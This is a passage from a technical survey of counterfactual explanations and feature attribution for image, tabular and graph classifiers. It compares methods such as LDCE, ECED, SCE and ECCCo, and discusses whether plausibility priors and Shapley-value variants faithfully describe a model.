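Farid and colleagues use the generator itself in place of the robust classifier. Their method, LDCE, uses a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a compressed code of the image. The model can predict the noise with or without a class label or caption, and the difference between the two predictions points towards the class. At each position in the code, LDCE keeps the gradient of the classifier being explained if it is within about 50° of this direction, and sets it to zero otherwise.

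The generator thus selects parts of the gradient but doesn't change their direction. The filter isn't very strict. In the version based on Stable Diffusion, each position has four numbers, so about 12% of unrelated directions would pass a 50° threshold by chance.

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, LDCE without the filter changed a ResNet-50's prediction 98.4% of the time, with an sFID of 27.1. With the filter and a generator trained on ImageNet classes, the sFID improved to 19.3 but the success rate fell to 83.1%. The filter evidently blocks many adversarial changes to the image, along with some that might be the only way to change the prediction.

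Farid and colleagues also checked some explanations on real photographs. Counterfactuals suggested that ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they lack the white head. They collected 50 photographs of such eagles from the internet, and the network misclassified 88% of them. Its error rates on two other suspected weaknesses, painted wooden spoons and closed-toe sandals, were 74% and 48%.

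Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that a robust helper can mislead viewers about where an explanation comes from. Their method, ECED, uses an existing technique to mark the region that supports the original class, then changes only that region by alternating between attacks on the classifier and light denoising. Each denoising pass removes little of the classifier's influence, so the effects of many attack steps can accumulate.

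The next table shows sFID, then the percentage of predictions changed. DVCE used a robust helper to explain a Swin transformer, and the other methods explained a ResNet-50.

| Classes | ACE | LDCE | DVCE | ECED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zebra, sorrel horse | 98.4 / 81.0 | 107.2 / 88.0 | 154.9 / 83.0 | 97.8 / 98.5 |
| Cheetah, cougar | 102.5 / 95.0 | 91.8 / 100.0 | 131.7 / 100.0 | 76.6 / 100.0 |
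| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | 160.4 / 97.0 | 140.7 / 99.0 | 176.3 / 100.0 | 71.2 / 100.0 |

ECED has the best figures, but the comparison is only rough because the classifiers differ and, as Luu and colleagues point out, sFID depends on how the photographs are split. Their generator also receives the name of the target class, so it may draw a Persian cat's long fur even if fur doesn't affect the classifier's output. LDCE uses the name only to filter gradients.

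ECED's mask can also hide evidence the network uses. If a network recognises white sharks partly by diving cages, an explanation that can edit only the original fish can't add a cage beside it. A smaller mask makes the edits sparser but changes fewer predictions. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share of changed predictions from 100% to 95%.

*CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching, in which a network learns a continuous path from noise to images, and gives the network the target as an extra input.

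### Concepts inside the generator

C-VCE, a July 2026 method by Oueslati and colleagues, builds named concepts into the diffusion model. Partway through each denoising step, the model predicts the probabilities of attributes such as "smiling" or "young" and uses these probabilities to finish the step. To make a counterfactual, the user switches a concept on or off. A classifier's gradient marks the regions that may change, and the program pulls the rest of the image back towards the original.

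The researchers used C-VCE and a latent version of DVCE to add smiles to CelebA images. C-VCE changed 97.9% of predictions and DVCE changed 99.8%. C-VCE's edits were smaller, with an average pixel distance of 0.0156 against 0.0227, but the sFIDs were almost equal at 11.42 and 11.65. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of DVCE's.

The difference grew with stronger guidance. As DVCE's success rate approached 100%, its sFID rose above 24, and the faces developed glowing teeth and white patches. C-VCE's images changed smoothly over the range of strengths tested.

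Oueslati and colleagues also used both methods to try to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. DVCE changed the beard classifier's prediction for 74.8% of the images, and C-VCE for 1.3%. They attribute C-VCE's low rate to its staying close to the data distribution, and DVCE's beards did look pasted on. But the classifier evidently responds to a beard on a woman's face, and someone checking how it treats unusual faces would need to know that.

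This experiment raises doubts about what C-VCE explains. The concept layer determines what a smile or a beard looks like, and the classifier influences only where the image may change. If a classifier recognised smiles by some odd cue, switching on the generator's "smile" concept would still draw an ordinary smile.

### More than one route to another class

Bender and colleagues argue that a small change that stays on the data manifold is not necessarily a good explanation. A classifier's output can also fluctuate accidentally along the manifold, and a search for the nearest change of prediction may exploit one of these fluctuations. The search may also find one way to change the prediction and miss others. In their example, a network changes its answer from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair gets darker, but also when the face gains a beard. Someone who saw only the darker hair would not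 suspect that the network uses signs of gender.

They adopt three requirements that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems:

- Fidelity: the change is plausible, and the network responds to it strongly, not just through an accidental bump.
- Understandability: only a few meaningful features change.
- Sufficiency: the user gets several different counterfactuals, enough to act on.

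The SCE method extends a search like ACE's. It trains a copy of the classifier to make the same predictions with an output that varies more smoothly with the image, partly by using adversarial examples, and follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model. The search stops only when the original classifier changes its prediction. After finding one counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes already used and searches again. It also undoes unneeded changes at every step, whereas ACE does so only at the end.

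To test fidelity, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of each classifier from a different random start and counted how often a successful counterfactual also changed the copy's prediction. They measured diversity by how differently two counterfactuals change an image's attributes. To measure gain, they retrained the classifier after a program with perfect knowledge of the data had reviewed the counterfactuals and suggested corrections. Gain is the percentage of errors that this removed.

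Each cell below gives the percentage of predictions changed, the percentage of those changes that also changed the copy's prediction, diversity, and gain. In three of the datasets, the classifier had learned a misleading cue: a copyright mark on photographs of smiling people, the brightness of the background behind a square, or the hospital that supplied a tissue sample.

| Dataset | ACE | DiME | SCE |
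|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smile | 99.0 / 98.0 / 19.2 / – | 100.0 / 91.0 / 42.4 / – | 81.0 / 92.6 / 72.9 / – |
| Blond hair | 51.0 / 80.4 / 46.6 / – | 92.0 / 64.1 / 51.9 / – | 91.0 / 97.8 / 75.5 / – |
| Smile with copyright mark | 34.0 / 55.9 / 1.8 / 37.8 | 88.5 / 12.4 / 0.0 / 3.0 | 94.0 / 100.0 / 30.9 / 69.6 |
| Square | 3.4 / 100.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 0.4 / 9.3 | 100.0 / 96.1 / 95.5 / 93.4 |
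| Tissue samples | 56.5 / 29.2 / 18.6 / 7.0 | 93.0 / 44.6 / 8.3 / −3.8 | 53.0 / 100.0 / 33.6 / 22.0 |

DiME's results on the copyright-mark data show the problem with success rates. It changed 88.5% of predictions, but only 12.4% of those changes also worked on the copy, or about 11% of all images. The rest probably exploited quirks of one set of weights, even though a diffusion model had kept the images near the data.

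The fidelity test favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches with one trained copy of the classifier and the test checks the result with another. Gain is fairer because it measures whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. However, its simulated reviewer has perfect knowledge and may notice cues that a person would miss.

Removing SCE's parts one at a time on the Square dataset only modestly supports the argument about missed routes. Without the step that blocks earlier changes, diversity fell from 95.5 to 7.4, but gain fell only from 93.4 to 89.9. Square has one dominant misleading cue, so a single good counterfactual may be enough to find it. Removing the diffusion model instead reduced gain to 32.8.

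The smooth copy mattered most. Without it, SCE changed only 2% of predictions. But the copy also raises the question that Farid and colleagues asked about DVCE's robust helper. SCE uses the copy to choose how to change the image, then checks that the original classifier's prediction has changed. It would probably miss a sharp, narrow response that the smoothing removes, whether that response is an accident of training or something the original classifier relies on in use.

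## Whether a plausible explanation still describes the model

A robust helper, a smoothed copy of the classifier and a generator that adds grass under lawn mowers all make explanations more plausible, but each can add something that the explained network never used. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a network in real use receives only realistic inputs, so its behaviour elsewhere is irrelevant and explanations should stay on the data. Others reply that a prior can make an explanation show what the data usually contain instead of what the model uses. The dispute is clearest in feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

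### Two features that are always equal

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model with two binary inputs whose output depends only on the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two features are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. At the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the explanation has to divide this 0.5 between the two features.

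Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by revealing the features one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when we know only the features in the set $S$. A feature's credit is the change in $v$ when we learn it, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the features. For the second feature this is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big]$$

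Interventional and conditional Shapley values both use $v(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. They differ in how they compute $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when we know that $x_2 = 1 $ but don't know $x_1$. Interventional Shapley values draw $x_1$ from all the data, which breaks its correlation with $x_2$. Conditional ones preserve the correlation by drawing $x_1$ only from data points where $x_2 = 1$, all of which have $x_1 = 1$.

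| Shapley values | $v(\{2\})$ | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional values correctly give no credit to the feature the model ignores, but computing them required running the model on $(0,1)$, an input that never occurs. The conditional values use only real inputs and give half the credit to the ignored feature. The ignored feature gets less credit when the correlation is weaker. If both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the conditional credits at $(1,1)$ are $1 - \rho/2$ and $\rho/2$, so at $\rho = 0.5$ the ignored feature still gets a quarter of the credit.

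The same choice arises with counterfactuals. The smallest change to $(0,0)$ that alters the output gives $(1,0)$, so a user can see that the model uses the first feature. A strict plausibility prior rules out $(1,0)$ and gives $(1,1)$ instead. Because both features have changed, the user can't tell which one mattered.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional values on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, we should set it by hand and leave the others alone. Merely observing that $x_2 = 1$ also tells us about $x_1$, so the conditional calculation mixes the effects of the two inputs.

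Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue the other side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If two features are always equal in the data, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ give the same output on every real input, yet interventional explanations credit only $x_1$ for the first and only $x_2$ for the second. Conditional explanations are the same for any two models that agree on the data. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional Shapley value for sex was zero, while its conditional explanation hardly changed.

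The two sides mean different things by "use". The fine-tuned network may not read the column for sex, but it can recover much of the same information from other columns. Interventional values measure how much the network relies on the column itself, while conditional values also count information about sex that it gets from other columns. An auditor looking for discrimination would want both, because the network can use a proxy for sex even when the interventional value is zero, and a nonzero conditional value may come from a harmless correlation.

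Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional values can be plainly wrong. They generated 20 features that were all noisy copies of one hidden bit, except that in 1% of the points the first five features copied the opposite bit. An outlier detector identified these points perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five largest values to the first five features, but between a quarter and two thirds of the interventional explanations did not, depending on the noise. Conditional explanations failed much less often. Frye and colleagues blame the model's uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold, but here the detector seems to have behaved properly. The interventional calculation splices features from different points. About half of the splices mix the two bits and really are outliers, so the errors come from comparing an outlier with a background full of artificial ones.

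A further result of theirs can serve either side. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the conditional value function becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x') \,\big|\, x'_S = x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

which no longer mentions the model. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training a separate classifier for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional Shapley value for a single fixed classifier. Conditional values therefore measure how well each feature predicts the label. For a scientist studying the data this is an advantage, but someone checking a particular model gets an answer that mostly concerns the data.

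Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that which kind of Shapley value to use depends on the application. For rejected loan applicants, they ranked features by each kind and replaced them with their averages one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. It had to, because the log odds in their model are linear. Moving feature $i$ to its mean $\mu_i$ lowers the log odds by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, and this amount is exactly the interventional Shapley value.

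Their other example is a search for genes that affect the response to a drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to genes that the model had left out. The researchers then switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, and its interventional values also reflected the correlations better. So changing the model and explaining it faithfully can sometimes produce an explanation that fits the data.

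Researchers still disagree about which values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditional values for measuring predictive importance. It also describes a compromise that calculates interventional values using only completions on the manifold. When two features are always equal, the value of one determines the value of the other, so this compromise would again give each feature 0.25.

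### Counterfactuals from the model's own distribution

A counterfactual that changes the prediction is accurate in the narrow sense that the model does give the new answer. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show that this guarantees little. They used three methods to change an MNIST classifier's prediction for a handwritten 9 to a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked like a 7. The classifier classified all three as 7s with high confidence. The realistic one came from REVISE, a method that searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, so its appearance depends on a second model.

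They call a counterfactual plausible if it could be a draw from $p(x \mid c)$, the real inputs of the target class. They call it faithful if it could be a draw from the model's own version of that distribution,

$$p_\theta(x \mid c) \propto e^{s_c(x)}$$

where $s_c$ is the target logit. This is exponential tilting with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior, so all the information about the class comes from the model. The researchers sample from it by the same noisy gradient ascent as in the earlier samplers, but without a step towards the data. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from such samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from training examples of the target class.

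Their method, ECCCo, minimises

$$L(x') + \lambda_1\, d(x', x) - \lambda_2\, s_c(x') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss and $d$ is the distance from the original. The third term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical under $p_\theta$. The last term penalises uncertainty, which the program measures by conformal prediction. This technique uses held-out data to decide how many labels remain reasonable for an input, and $\Omega$ grows with that number. A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the directions in which the data vary most, which adds a mild plausibility prior.

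The next table shows unfaithfulness, then implausibility, for an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models (JEMs), both trained on California house prices. JEMs learn to generate the data as well as classify them. Wachter is the baseline that penalises only distance, and Schut makes greedy changes until the model is confident.

| Method | Ordinary ensemble | JEM ensemble |
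|---|---:|---:|
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 |
| Schut | 4.00 / 1.15 | 1.59 / 1.10 |
| Wachter | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are about equally plausible for the ordinary ensemble and the JEMs, although the ordinary ensemble's own samples look quite unlike the data. A user who saw only these counterfactuals could not tell that the models differ. ECCCo's counterfactuals, by contrast, are nearly three times as implausible for the ordinary ensemble as for the JEMs. For the JEMs, REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo, so a prior from outside the model seems to do little harm when the model has learned the data well.

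The faithfulness scores should be treated with some caution. ECCCo raises the target logit, and the samples that define faithfulness are generated by raising the same logit, so the measure favours ECCCo. Without the logit term, ECCCo's unfaithfulness on the ordinary ensemble was 4.03, almost the same as the baseline's. The differences on MNIST are also tiny, with all five methods scoring between 0.243 and 0.248 for an ordinary network. And because the scores use average distance, a point in the middle of a class can score better than a real example near its edge.

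The results do not fully support Altmeyer and colleagues' claim that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned realistic explanations. For a convolutional network on MNIST, ECCCo's implausibility was 0.387, worse than the baseline's 0.335, yet the researchers still judged an example from this network plausible by eye. Their definition of faithfulness also has the usual weakness of a uniform prior, since for an ordinary image classifier $p_\theta$ may put most of its probability on static.

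### Training a model whose faithful counterfactuals are plausible

If a model's faithful counterfactuals look wrong, one can retrain the model instead of improving the pictures. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do this by generating counterfactuals during training:

1. Choose some training examples and a random target class for each.
2. Search for a counterfactual $x'$ by gradient descent until the model's probability for the target class passes a threshold.
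3. Pick a real example $x^+$ of the target class and add the difference $s_c(x') - s_c(x^+)$ to the training loss.
4. Take a slightly changed input from early in the search and train the model to keep the original label for it.

The third step trains the model to give real members of a class higher target logits than its counterfactuals. If the counterfactual has a target logit of 5 and the real example has 3, the added loss is 2, and training lowers the first logit and raises the second. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two effects begin to cancel. The last step is a form of adversarial training that reuses the program's earlier computations.

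The researchers compared networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets. The first four in the table are synthetic, the next four contain census, housing and credit records, and the last is MNIST. ECCCo, without its uncertainty term, generated the counterfactuals for both training and testing. The middle columns show how much implausibility fell, measured first by average distance and then by MMD. The last column shows how often the search reached the target class, first for the conventionally trained networks and then for the others.

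| Dataset | Distance, reduction | MMD, reduction | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate clusters | 26.3% | 51.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Circles | 58.9% | 93.8% | 51% → 100% |
| Moons | 19.6% | 8.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% | −27.7% | 98% → 86% |
| Adult | 0.2% | 34.4% | 99% → 68% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 63.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 50.4% | 100% → 72% |
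| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 24.8% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | −70.3% | 100% → 100% |

Counterfactual Training usually works, but the average reductions of 15.6% and 25.3% are not very informative. The MMD figure for MNIST has a standard error of 218 percentage points, and without MNIST the average MMD reduction is 37%. The plausibility figures also cover only successful searches. On Adult and the credit card data, about three in ten searches fail after this training, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the worst counterfactuals.

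The trained networks also resisted adversarial attacks much better, and their ordinary accuracy fell substantially on only one dataset, Give Me Some Credit. When REVISE rather than ECCCo supplied the training counterfactuals, the gains were smaller and implausibility was more likely to rise. This is indirect evidence about the dispute, because a counterfactual that a separate generator has already made realistic doesn't expose the model's mistake, which leaves training with less to correct.

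The method can also make a model less sensitive to features that people can't change, such as age. On the credit card data, the measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. However, the test used integrated gradients, which follow a straight line from a random starting point to the real input and pass through many unrealistic combinations of feature values. As in the census experiment, a measured sensitivity of zero doesn't rule out proxies, and the researchers acknowledge that other features may carry the same information.

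Counterfactual Training still helped when used only in the second half of training, so an owner might be able to fine-tune an existing model with it.

### What a maximum can reveal

A related problem is that a network may process class-level images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They made images for its output classes with Olah and colleagues' method, which relies on simple priors such as random transformations. At each layer, they measured how strongly the activations for a synthetic image correlated with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

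The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a real cat than to those for an aeroplane or a pizza. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

Stronger priors would probably do better on this test, but the experiment doesn't include them. VITAL's design might almost guarantee that it passes, even though its class images need not depend on the network's final layer. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

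They also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a maximum. Suppose a perfect search finds the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, along with the scores themselves. Guessing halfway between those scores for a new input would never be wrong by more than half the range. If all we know is that the function is a neural network, no way of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. We can't even reliably tell whether a new input scores closer to the maximum or the minimum.

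The limit holds even for some very simple functions. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The maximum is always 1, at $(1,1)$, and the minimum is always 0, at $(0,0)$. With $a = 0.99$ the function depends almost entirely on the first feature, and with $a = 0.01$ on the second, but the visualisations are identical. At $(1,0)$ the two functions give 0.99 and 0.01.

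This is a worst-case result about all possible inputs. A user who cares only about data in which the two features are equal could predict both functions perfectly. The theorem also assumes that we see only the extremes, whereas a sampler such as EnergyDPS can show inputs at several levels of activation. Still, the theorem shows that we can't tell from a convincing image of the maximum which of its features the network needs.

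Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely affecting its accuracy. They therefore advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network that someone else trained, and recommend them for exploring a network rather than confirming what it does.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether priors hide a classifier's faults by planting one. The classifier for the Square dataset relied on the brightness of the background instead of the square in front of it. Bender and colleagues compared how often counterfactuals changed the background with how often the background dominated the classifier's decision. SCE, ACE and DiME all used a diffusion model as the prior, but the ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE and 0% for DiME, so DiME's counterfactuals missed the planted fault entirely.

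The prior did not cause this, since removing the diffusion model from SCE worsened the results. The ratio fell to 55%, and the share of successful counterfactuals that also worked on a retrained copy of the classifier fell from 96% to 41%. In this test, the prior helped reveal the fault by blocking adversarial noise, but only when combined with a search that could find the background. Results also vary with the classifier. With the misleading copyright mark, corrections based on SCE's counterfactuals removed 70% of a convolutional network's errors but only 31% of a vision transformer's.

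Even a counterfactual with no outside prior may not help people much. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) uses an invertible network as both classifier and generator. The network turns an image into a code $z$ and computes the logit as $w \cdot z + b$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the code raises the logit by exactly $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. Running the same network backwards turns the new code into an image, so no second model can add details.

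Sixt and colleagues used images of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in leg position. They made colour and block shape correlate with the kind of animal, then checked what the network had learned by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs altered 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and the irrelevant background 2.6%. In a user study, 240 people judged which attributes mattered to the network. Those who saw counterfactuals identified some attributes more accurately than those who saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's logit, but the two groups did about equally well overall. The biases were weak by design, so a more obvious shortcut might have given a different result.

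Counterfactuals look more useful for testing a specific suspicion. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes ten classifiers for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, trained with increasingly strong correlations between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. A generator then changed only the view. The share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% with the strongest. The classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real test images with the same bias, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. The 11% is a baseline, since some of those changes may be due to the generator's mistakes.

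This test worked because the researchers already knew which variable to change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests that, in an open-ended search, a change in a feature that doesn't cause the label may also point to a shortcut. But a generator may change that feature only because it usually accompanies the others, as $x_2$ changed along with $x_1$.

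Plausible counterfactuals may also leave out shortcuts. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) trained new classifiers on plausible counterfactuals, each labelled with the class it had induced. The new classifiers were accurate on ordinary inputs, so the counterfactuals must have contained real evidence for their classes. The classifiers also showed much less bias from misleading correlations. This is good for a new classifier, but if the original one relied on those correlations, its counterfactuals evidently conveyed them less well than the rest of what it had learned, which would be a defect in an explanation.

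### Checking what the prior added

Showing the explanation at several prior weights $\lambda$ can reveal which changes are due to the prior. Suppose we explain the model $f = x_1$ at $(0,0)$, each changed feature adds a penalty of 1, and $(1,0)$ is a thousand times rarer than $(1,1)$. Both points have the same target-class score, so the search returns $(1,1)$ if the gain in plausibility, $\lambda \log 1000$, exceeds the penalty for the extra change, which happens when $\lambda$ is above about 0.14. Below that value, the search returns $(1,0)$, and a reader who sees both results can tell that the prior caused the change in the second feature.

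In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) show how such a report might look. They used a diffusion model to add glasses to a face, with four different multipliers on the class score. These multipliers correspond to prior weights of 10, 3.3, 2 and 1.4 here, with the weight on closeness falling in the same proportion.

| Prior weight | Distance from original | Classifier's confidence | Extra bits per value |
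|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.37 | 96.2% | −0.56 |
| 3.3 | 0.37 | 98.9% | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 99.9% | −0.51 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 99.7% | −0.56 |

The last column estimates how much more information the diffusion model needs to encode the edited face than the original photograph. All four values are negative, so the model assigns the edited faces a higher probability than the real photograph. The glasses were harder to recognise at the highest prior weight, where the classifier was also least confident. A wider range of weights would have been more informative, since even the lowest weight kept the images well within the data distribution. But at very low weights, image searches tend to end in noise, so the network may still use a feature that disappears there.

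A stronger check is to use the suspected pattern to make a prediction about new inputs and test it. Wang and Shen did this for their House-X rule by attaching wrong shapes to graphs. *UNMASK* (2026) does something similar for text classifiers, using real texts that contain the suspected cue but are not labeled as the cue suggests. It tests whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue.

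The same test would work for grass and lawn mowers. Suppose a network wrongly detects a lawn mower in 24 of 200 photographs of grass and in 8 of 200 photographs without grass. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grassy photographs may also contain more fences and sheds, so it would still be worth editing the grass out of some of them and running the network again.

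When a cue and the true evidence always occur together, real examples can't show which one the model uses. In the data for $f = x_1$, no example has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so someone has to construct one, even though it will be out-of-distribution. Whether the answer matters depends on how long the correlation will last. If a hospital starts taking its X-rays from a different view, combinations missing from the training data become ordinary inputs.

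## Whether the explanations are realistic

We can test a suspected pattern on new inputs, but realism has no equally direct test. Most papers compare a few statistics of generated and real inputs, or pass both through another network. The choice of statistic or network can determine which method ranks first.

### Graph statistics that disagree

Das and Heindorf compared real graphs with the output of XGNN, GNNInterpreter, D4Explainer, their own DiGNNExplainer, and a variational autoencoder baseline. They used 50 graphs of 5 to 15 nodes and averaged the MMD over the classes. Each cell below gives the MMD for node degrees, clustering and spectrum, in that order, and lower values are better.

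| Dataset | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | D4Explainer | Autoencoder | DiGNNExplainer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 0.216 / 0.853 / 0.080 | 0.240 / 1.002 / 0.071 | 0.603 / 0.033 / 0.587 | 0.683 / 1.031 / 0.062 | 0.213 / 0 / 1.042 |
| DBLP | 0.802 / 0.983 / 0.054 | 0.946 / 1.311 / 0.077 | 0.493 / 0.001 / 0.111 | 0.136 / 0 / 0.570 | 0.096 / 0 / 0.556 |
| IMDB | 1.138 / 1.122 / 0.064 | 0.730 / 1.161 / 0.058 | 0.356 / 0.806 / 0.051 | 0.205 / 0 / 0.590 | 0.062 / 0 / 0.288 |
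| BA-Shapes | 0.103 / 0.138 / 0.041 | 1.223 / 1.070 / 0.043 | 0.980 / 1.037 / 0.042 | 1.319 / 1.006 / 1.021 | 0.404 / 0.891 / 1.021 |
| Tree-Cycle | 0.239 / 0.378 / 0.239 | 1.261 / 1.480 / 0.047 | 0.644 / 0.829 / 0.046 | 1.484 / 1.660 / 0.778 | 0.174 / 0.777 / 1.026 |
| Tree-Grids | 0.172 / 0.880 / 0.047 | 0.976 / 1.405 / 0.046 | 0.625 / 1.181 / 0.043 | 0.860 / 1.404 / 0.296 | 0.129 / 0.060 / 0.258 |
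| BA-3Motif | 0.174 / 0.247 / 0.060 | 1.411 / 1.251 / 0.068 | 1.371 / 0.968 / 0.066 | 0.768 / 0.652 / 0.641 | 0.113 / 0.272 / 0.728 |

Das and Heindorf conclude that DiGNNExplainer generates the most realistic graphs. It has the best degree score on six of the seven datasets, but one of the two worst spectrum scores on all seven. On MUTAG, it scores slightly better than GNNInterpreter on degrees (0.213 against 0.240) and much better on clustering (0 against 1.002), but about 15 times worse on spectrum (1.042 against 0.071). The D4Explainer paper adds the three scores. By that total, XGNN is the best method on MUTAG, with 1.149 against DiGNNExplainer's 1.255, although its only chemical constraint is a handwritten valency rule.

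Adding the scores assumes that they share a scale. Suppose a statistic equals 0 for every real graph and 1 for every generated one. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is $2 - 2e^{-1/2} \approx 0.79$ at width 1 but about 0.01 at width 10. Comparing methods on one statistic at a time is safer. The gap between 1.042 and 0.071 on a single statistic is large, since the squared MMD can't exceed 2 with this kind of kernel. Comparing two halves of the real data would show how low a perfect generator's score would be likely to get, but the table doesn't include this comparison.

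A perfect clustering score can be easy to get. Clustering depends on triangles, which are rare in molecules, so even a plain chain of atoms scores well. On IMDB, edges join films to directors and actors, so no graph that passes DiGNNExplainer's schema check can contain a triangle. The zeros on that dataset are therefore probably due more to the check than to the generators.

The poor spectrum scores are harder to explain. The spectrum usually comes from a matrix called the Laplacian, which has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the graph. Only 731 of the 1,536 molecules DiGNNExplainer generated for MUTAG were connected, compared with 1,242 for the autoencoder, which has the best spectrum score on that dataset. But DiGNNExplainer's spectrum score was still 0.728 on BA-3Motif, where 1,525 of its 1,536 graphs were connected.

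### Whether the molecule could exist

None of these statistics shows whether a molecule is chemically possible. For example, a molecule may have an NO₂ group, in which a nitrogen atom is bonded to a carbon and two oxygens. Swapping the nitrogen with one of the oxygens doesn't change the graph's degrees, triangles, eigenvalues or number of atoms of each type, but it gives that oxygen three neighbours, one more than its usual valency allows. In the MUTAG comparison, Das and Heindorf gave every node the single type "atom", so the comparison could not detect even a wrong mix of atoms, and all five methods got a perfect score for node types.

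A program could check the valency of every generated molecule, but counting neighbours, as XGNN does, isn't enough, because bonds can be double and atoms can carry a charge. In a real NO₂ group, the nitrogen's bonds add up to four, which is possible only because the atom has a positive charge. A check that ignored charges would reject the group that matters most for mutagenicity, so it would be sensible to test any such check on real molecules first.

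Passing the valency check isn't sufficient either. Five carbon atoms all bonded to one another would pass, so someone would still have to judge whether the compound could be stable. Das and Heindorf report neither the share of molecules that obey valency nor an assessment by chemists, and Hu and Liu offered only a few pictures as evidence that GCFX generates possible molecules. The claim that such methods produce realistic molecules is therefore largely untested.

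### What FID leaves out

Because FID measures a whole set of images, one bad explanation barely changes it. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images. If 999 of 1,000 counterfactuals match that distribution and one lies ten standard deviations from the mean, the feature adds only about 0.0024 to the FID. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) points out that FID also ignores which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a generator that returned realistic images unrelated to the inputs would score very well.

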